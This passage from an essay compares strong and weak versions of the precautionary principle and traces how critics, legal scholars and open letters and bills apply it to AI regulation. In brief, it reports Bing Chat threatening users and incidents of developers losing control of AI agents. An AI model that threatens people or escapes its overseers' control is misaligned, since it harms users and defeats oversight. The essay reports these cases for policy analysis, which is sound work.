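Sunstein also discusses arsenic in American drinking water. The government proposed to lower the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would cost more than $200 million a year and might save anywhere from five lives to more than a hundred. The head of the EPA feared the expense would close local water companies and leave people to dig wells with even more arsenic. A rule against every possible risk to health would forbid both the old limit and the new one. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they concentrate on one danger at a time and are troubled more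 by losses from something new than by benefits they never receive.

The charge that weak versions are trivial is the less convincing half of the argument. Sunstein accepts that they are useful against views such as those in a 1998 poll, in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that costly steps against global warming should wait until "we are sure" it is a problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that opponents of regulation have often relied on the lack of conclusive proof.

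Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats the weak version as a rule about how to decide, which says that officials should not use methods that break down when the science is uncertain. This excludes cost-benefit analysis that needs a numerical probability. In the worked example, such an analysis gives no answer until someone picks a figure between zero and 3%.

The charge of paralysis depends partly on Sunstein's broad definition. Most formulations apply only to serious harms, and according to the encyclopedia, the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equally balanced. But Steel does not think a threshold solves the problem, because the side effects of a precaution may also be bad and plausible enough to cross it. The principle would then recommend both for and against the precaution.

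Sandin suggested judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. On this view, antibiotics before surgery count as a precaution against infection even if they also promote the evolution of resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nobody has a good reason to leave resistance out of the decision.

### Proportionality, catastrophe and ruin

Steel's own solution is to make proportionality precise. It has two parts:

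- **Consistency.** A version of the principle may not recommend a precaution if the same version also recommends against it.
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass this test, officials choose the least costly.

Officials begin with a safety target. They then look for the lowest requirement of evidence at which the rule does not contradict itself.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version from Steel that says society should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe. Greenhouse gas emissions meet this condition because warming could severely harm many millions of people. In Steel's view, a carbon tax does not. An effective tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, according to the review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*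 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The rule therefore recommends restricting emissions but doesn't recommend against the tax.

This answers Sunstein where the danger on one side is much worse. It helps less if both options could end in catastrophe and the evidence for each is equally good, because requiring stronger evidence would then exclude both dangers. The reviewer also objects that Steel never defines a catastrophe or explains how to compare a medical one with an economic one, a comparison on which the climate example depends. Another objection is that Steel counts harms at least twice, because precautionary scientists would report dangers more readily and regulators would then apply a precautionary rule to their reports.

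Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) starts from maximin, a rule that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, maximin is absurdly cautious. In the worked example it would always choose a ban, however small the chance of harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the four conditions under which Gardiner would use it:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
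- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner thinks buying insurance fits this pattern and climate policy may too. Disagreements about the climate would then be about whether the conditions hold.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy, because almost any sensible rule will recommend a measure that is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires little sacrifice. Gardiner therefore avoids paralysis but risks making the principle trivial. The core cases also don't show which rule to follow once the conditions no longer hold.

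The encyclopedia has an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which two cautious rules conflict. A lake is dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, which counts as −5, while the death of the lake counts as −12. The worst possible result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin, which picks the option with the better worst result, favors leaving the lake alone. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best that was possible in the same circumstances. Treating the lake needlessly falls 5 short of that best result, while failing to treat a lake that the chemical could have saved falls 7 short, so this rule favors treatment.

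Gardiner's first condition also means, oddly, that his rule would no longer apply if scientists established that the chance of a catastrophe was exactly 2%, even though the catastrophe would be just as bad. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) avoids this by giving more weight to worse scenarios even when the probabilities are known, but this still requires deciding how much more weight to give them.

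Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, apply the principle only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. In those cases, they require the proponents of an action to show with scientific near-certainty that it is safe. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough for local harms.

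They give two reasons. First, small risks of ruin accumulate. If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the probability of ruin reaches about 63% after 10,000 exposures and 99% after 50,000. Second, ruin is permanent, so they treat the harm as infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

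Taleb and colleagues reject the charge that the principle leads to paralysis, because they apply it only to risks that could endanger humanity. Crossing the road falls outside it, as do vaccination and small amounts of nuclear energy. Genetically modified crops fall within it because they can breed with wild plants and spread beyond control. Just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe, Taleb and colleagues argue that a good record so far does not show the crops are safe.

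The argument from infinite harm rules out more than Taleb and colleagues intend. If the loss is infinite, even near-certainty of safety is not enough, because the small remaining chance of harm still carries an infinite expected loss. They avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, including those from the ordinary variations that life on Earth has survived for three billion years. The important decision is then which risks to treat that way, and we cannot derive the answer from the mathematics of infinity.

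Sunstein's objection also applies if either choice could lead to ruin, since two infinite losses cannot be compared. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that it is usually wiser to remove the activity that causes a threat than to add a new intervention, which may bring systemic risks of its own. This does not help when the technology in question itself protects against ruin.

It is also unclear how much evidence is needed to place a technology in the forbidden class. Taleb and colleagues hold that analysts can recognise a systemic risk from how connected a system is, without knowing how the harm would occur. The spread of modified crops shows that a mistake could travel far, but farmers and consumers might still recover from a mistake that reached every field. Opponents could thus bring a technology under the principle with a general argument about its reach, and its proponents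 would then need near-certain evidence to remove it.

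## Which version do people mean when they argue about AI?

The best-known critics of precaution in AI policy usually define the precautionary principle as its prohibitory version, which forbids an activity until its proponent shows that it is safe enough. This generalization is based on a handful of prominent texts rather than a systematic count. Defenders more often start with wording like that of Rio's Principle 15, though some end with something much stricter.

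### The critics' definition

Writers on both sides cite a definition from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines the principle as the idea that governments should restrict an innovation that might harm people or the environment until its proponents prove that it is harmless.

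This gives strict answers to two questions that the Wingspread Statement left open: what the proponent has to prove and what happens if the proof fails. Principle 15 doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone.

ITIF's examples of precautionary policies are looser than the definition. ITIF counts bans, permission requirements and costly operating rules. A proposed National Algorithms Safety Board, which would license major algorithms before companies used them, fits the definition well, as does a 2018 Minnesota bill to ban autonomous vehicles until they were proven safe. But ITIF also includes a New York taxi association's call to keep self-driving cars off the roads for 50 years because drivers might lose their jobs. That concern is economic and has little to do with scientific uncertainty.

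In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022) goes further, describing a rule that restricts innovations until their creators can prove that they will not cause "any theoretical harms". This definition drops the threshold of serious damage and the need for some evidence of a threat. Even the World Charter for Nature, the strictest of the international texts, applies its toughest rule only to activities likely to pose a significant risk. Thierer presents the Wingspread Statement as the classic formulation but omits its sentence on the burden of proof, which would best support his definition.

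Thierer says almost all versions of the principle treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent", and Thierer's 2023 R Street paper, *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, repeats the phrase. The phrase describes the approval of new medicines fairly well, since a drug stays off the market until its maker has produced the required evidence. It overstates the Wingspread version, under which a proponent who fails to prove safety might face only a warning label, and it does not describe the Rio version at all.

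Some advocates have held the strict view that critics attack. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, quotes a 2002 formulation by the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder, under which a risky activity may not go ahead until evidence shows "that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto calls this "super-strong" and notes that, read literally, it requires 100% certainty, more than a criminal court needs to convict. The economist John Quiggin, replying to a critic, also wrote that innovators would have to demonstrate harmlessness in advance. But Quiggin (2023) applies the principle to some fields, such as new medicines, but not others, such as new restaurant menus.

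Thierer's alternative is permissionless innovation, which allows new technologies by default. The main argument for it is that engineers discover many faults only when people use a product, so a rule that prevents trials also prevents the discoveries that would make the product safer. Thierer adds that rules written in advance can miss harms that nobody foresaw. This approach works as long as society can survive the mistakes.

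Both critics make an exception for catastrophes. ITIF accepts the principle for nuclear power because a mistake can do so much harm. Thierer accepts it for autonomous weapons, and would generally allow the strictest controls where the potential harm is, for example, "irreversible" or "catastrophic". So they disagree with many of the principle's defenders more about whether advanced AI is one of these exceptions than about the principle itself. In 2019 ITIF was sure it was not, and quoted a robotics executive who thought there was almost no chance of an AI scientist building a murderous superintelligence.

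More recent opponents of AI regulation sometimes don't define precaution. In *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026), Dickinson argues that existing tort, contract and criminal law can deal with most harms from AI, and that legislators who act early know too little and tend to protect large incumbents. Dickinson's introduction cites Thierer on the "precautionary mindset", but the argument is about new technology laws in general, including those that nobody would call precautionary. In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Rosner and Bakir define precaution simply as acting before full certainty, and complain that some policymakers in Britain and America portray precaution as luddism.

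### Andreessen and nuclear power

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claims in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear ...".

The German record contradicts this. The Vorsorgeprinzip grew mainly out of air pollution policy, and although nuclear law also required Vorsorge, the Kalkar decision left reactor licensing in place. Kaivanto's short history names acid rain, North Sea pollution and climate change as the problems behind the principle and does not mention reactors.

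Andreessen would have a stronger case if his claim were about how opponents of nuclear power later used the principle rather than about its invention, since a rule that demands proof of safety obviously helps them. He also writes that the principle would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire. This is plausible for Blackwelder's version, but not for Principle 15, which doesn't forbid any activity.

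### From Rio to a duty to regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden use the principle to argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the wording of Principle 15 and reach that duty in several steps.

They first argue that the principle has become part of general international law. Treaties on the climate, the oceans and biodiversity contain it, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. They then extend it beyond the environment, citing treaties on chemicals and a European court that applied it to health and consumer safety. Both steps are open to dispute, as they acknowledge in their footnotes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel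 found that no international court had settled the principle's status, and at least one legal scholar holds that general international law confines it to the environment. Principle 15 itself refers only to "environmental degradation".

The paper also argues that AI meets Rio's threshold of serious or irreversible damage. It cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Experts disagree about whether the threat is real, but under Principle 15 that disagreement does not justify delay. The paper quotes small island states, which argued for early action on the climate in 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

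The hardest step is from saying that uncertainty is no excuse to saying that states must act. Druzin and colleagues rely on Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who wrote that the principle could "potentially" be an obligation. They also rely on the 2011 opinion, which linked precaution to states' ordinary duty to take reasonable care and applied that duty where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Both sources are respectable support, but the opinion concerned seabed mining.

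The paper relies on the right to life because human rights tribunals, which already have jurisdiction over states, could enforce the duty. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle when it ruled that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks and inform the public. Those risks came from a known industrial activity, so a claimant who sued over a future AI system would have to persuade the judges to go much further.

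The argument stays fairly close to Rio until the authors discuss the burden of proof. They concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to read a reversal into a treaty on a shared river. They still call it "logical" to put the burden on AI developers, who hold most of the information, and conclude that no authority should let an AI product onto the market until its potential adverse effects "are fully understood".

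Developers hold the information, which is a good reason to make them produce it. It is a weaker reason to impose a separate burden, under which they lose whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Since nobody fully understands how an advanced model will behave, that burden would probably keep all advanced models off the market.

Druzin and colleagues treat costs as the Rio Declaration does. They take "cost-effective" to mean the cheapest way of reaching a goal, and reject the idea that governments must first show that the benefits of regulating AI exceed the costs. They even cite Sunstein in support, because his later work accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability.

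### How loose wording hardens

The critics' best reply is that the principle's official wording matters less than how people apply it. In a Progress Forum discussion of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, one commenter argues that the principle "has become more like a bias towards inaction". The commenter quotes the science writer Matt Ridley, who believes that in the European Union a superficially sensible idea "morphed" into a way to block new technologies, because officials consider an innovation's hazards but not its likely benefits.

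Ridley's claim is wrong about the EU's written policy, since the Commission's Communication tells officials to examine benefits as well as costs. But his claim is about practice, and there is some evidence for it. ITIF points to countries that restricted genetically modified crops despite what it describes as a virtually unanimous scientific consensus that they are safe. The North Sea ministers dropped most of their demand for evidence within three years. Druzin and colleagues shift similarly within one article, starting with the Rio formulation and ending with almost the exact test in the World Charter for Nature.

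Strict rules can also be weakened. Sweden's government let the Rönnskär metal works keep operating even though the operator had not met its burden of proof. Kaivanto reports that the European Commission has adopted an "innovation principle" alongside the precautionary principle, and that the innovation principle guided the drafting of the EU's AI Act. These cases are too few to show how often loosely worded rules become stricter.

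### Regulating in order to learn

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a different case for early regulation, and mentions the precautionary principle only when describing an argument against it by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper criticizes the demand for strong evidence before governments regulate AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made such a demand when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. So did Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, who wanted to keep the existing rules until people understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

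Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a good record can mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful flights. They add that industry has an interest in asking for more research, as tobacco companies did. A prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies.

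Their solution is to treat substantive and process regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. A lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. The authors list 15 such measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

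In Sachs's terms, this moves the burden of production to developers and leaves the burden of persuasion with the government. It would fix a flaw Sachs found in the old American chemicals law, which discouraged companies from studying their own products. Casper and colleagues describe the same incentive in AI and quote legal advice warning engineers against putting a design's dangers in writing.

They consider the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the possible harms. This claim is easier to accept for registration than for independent testing. Their measures also do not determine what a government should do if the reports reveal a serious but unproven danger. They leave that decision to legislators, who would at least have the reports.

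### Kaivanto's two kinds of error

Kaivanto tries to bring the two sides together by comparing the costs of a regulator's two possible mistakes, wrongly stopping a harmless innovation (a type I error) and wrongly allowing a harmful one (type II). Kaivanto borrows a rule from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on noisy evidence. The regulator should step in if the evidence is at least *R* times as probable for a harmful technology as for a harmless one, where

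*R* = (probability of harmless ÷ probability of harmful) × (cost of wrongly stopping ÷ cost of wrongly allowing).

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being harmful, and wrongly allowing it would cause 1,000 times as much loss as wrongly stopping it, with each loss measured relative to the right decision. Then *R* is 9 × 1/1,000, or 0.009, and the regulator should allow the technology only if the test result is more than about 111 times as probable for a harmless technology as for a harmful one.

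If the test is crude, almost nothing will pass. Suppose results for harmless and harmful technologies follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Only about one harmless technology in 78,000 would pass, so the regulator should intervene now rather than wait for the test. Kaivanto calls this weak precaution. If wrongly stopping a technology were by far the worse mistake, the same formula would lead the regulator to approve it at once, which is the weak innovation principle. Now suppose the original example had a much better test, with the curves five standard deviations apart. About 94% of harmless technologies would pass, so it would make sense to wait and monitor.

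The weak versions of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible because both require the regulator to count all the costs, including those of lost innovation. The strong versions conflict because supporters of one refuse to trade safety for anything else, and supporters of the other refuse to trade innovation. Kaivanto classes ITIF's position as a strong version of the innovation principle, and Blackwelder's as its precautionary counterpart.

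The compatibility follows largely from how Kaivanto defines the two principles. Kaivanto reads "cost-effective" in Principle 15 as requiring that benefits exceed costs, a reading Druzin and colleagues reject. The formula also requires a probability of harm, which nobody can calculate reliably under uncertainty in Knight's sense. Kaivanto admits that interest groups would dispute the costs, and that people who do not trust the science at all would split between those who want to stop everything and those who want to allow everything.

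Kaivanto favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product on a small scale for a limited time while officials watch. Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices in 2024. But Kaivanto does not think the model covers general-purpose AI systems. They have too many possible uses for anyone to list the losses from each error, and copies spread easily across borders. The public letters and the American bills are mostly about these systems.

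### Letters, bills and disclosure laws

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, which they did not do. The proposed pause could have ended without proof of safety, but the letter also asked companies to develop powerful systems only once there was justified confidence in their safety, under shared protocols that would make them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This second demand puts the burden of proof on developers and, unusually, names a standard of proof, the one that criminal courts use.

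The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is stricter. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. This is the prohibitory version of the principle, though the statement doesn't name it. The demand for public support has no counterpart in Rio, but it resembles Wingspread's call for an open and democratic process.

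The MONitor Act, which the American senator Adam Schiff proposed in 2026, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Medicines need the same kind of prior approval. How strict the bill would be depends on the evidence the regulator would accept. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) cites expert warnings and incidents in which developers had already lost control of AI agents, so the case for the bill rests partly on observed harm and partly on precaution.

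Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes another Senate draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Unlike a system of prior approval, a power to block lets a company release its model unless officials act. If officials have to justify the block, the company can release its model when the evidence is inconclusive.

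California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require much less. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Both laws require developers to supply information but not to get approval. Casper and colleagues recommend process rules of this kind.

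The European Parliament named the precautionary principle in a 2017 resolution on AI and robotics. The articles of the EU's 2024 AI Act do not name it, although they ban some uses of AI and require providers to assess high-risk systems before selling them. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models names the principle for risks that no one can yet assess fully with the available data.

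| Text | Demand | What developers must show | Closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Pause the largest training runs for at least six months | Later systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Prohibitory, after a temporary halt |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Ban development | Scientific consensus on safety, with public support | Prohibitory |
| MONITOR Act, proposed 2026 | Approval before release | Whatever the regulator requires | Prior approval |
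| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; government may block unsafe models | Nothing before release, unless officials step in | Case-by-case restriction |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents | How they manage risks, but not that a model is safe | Burden of production only |
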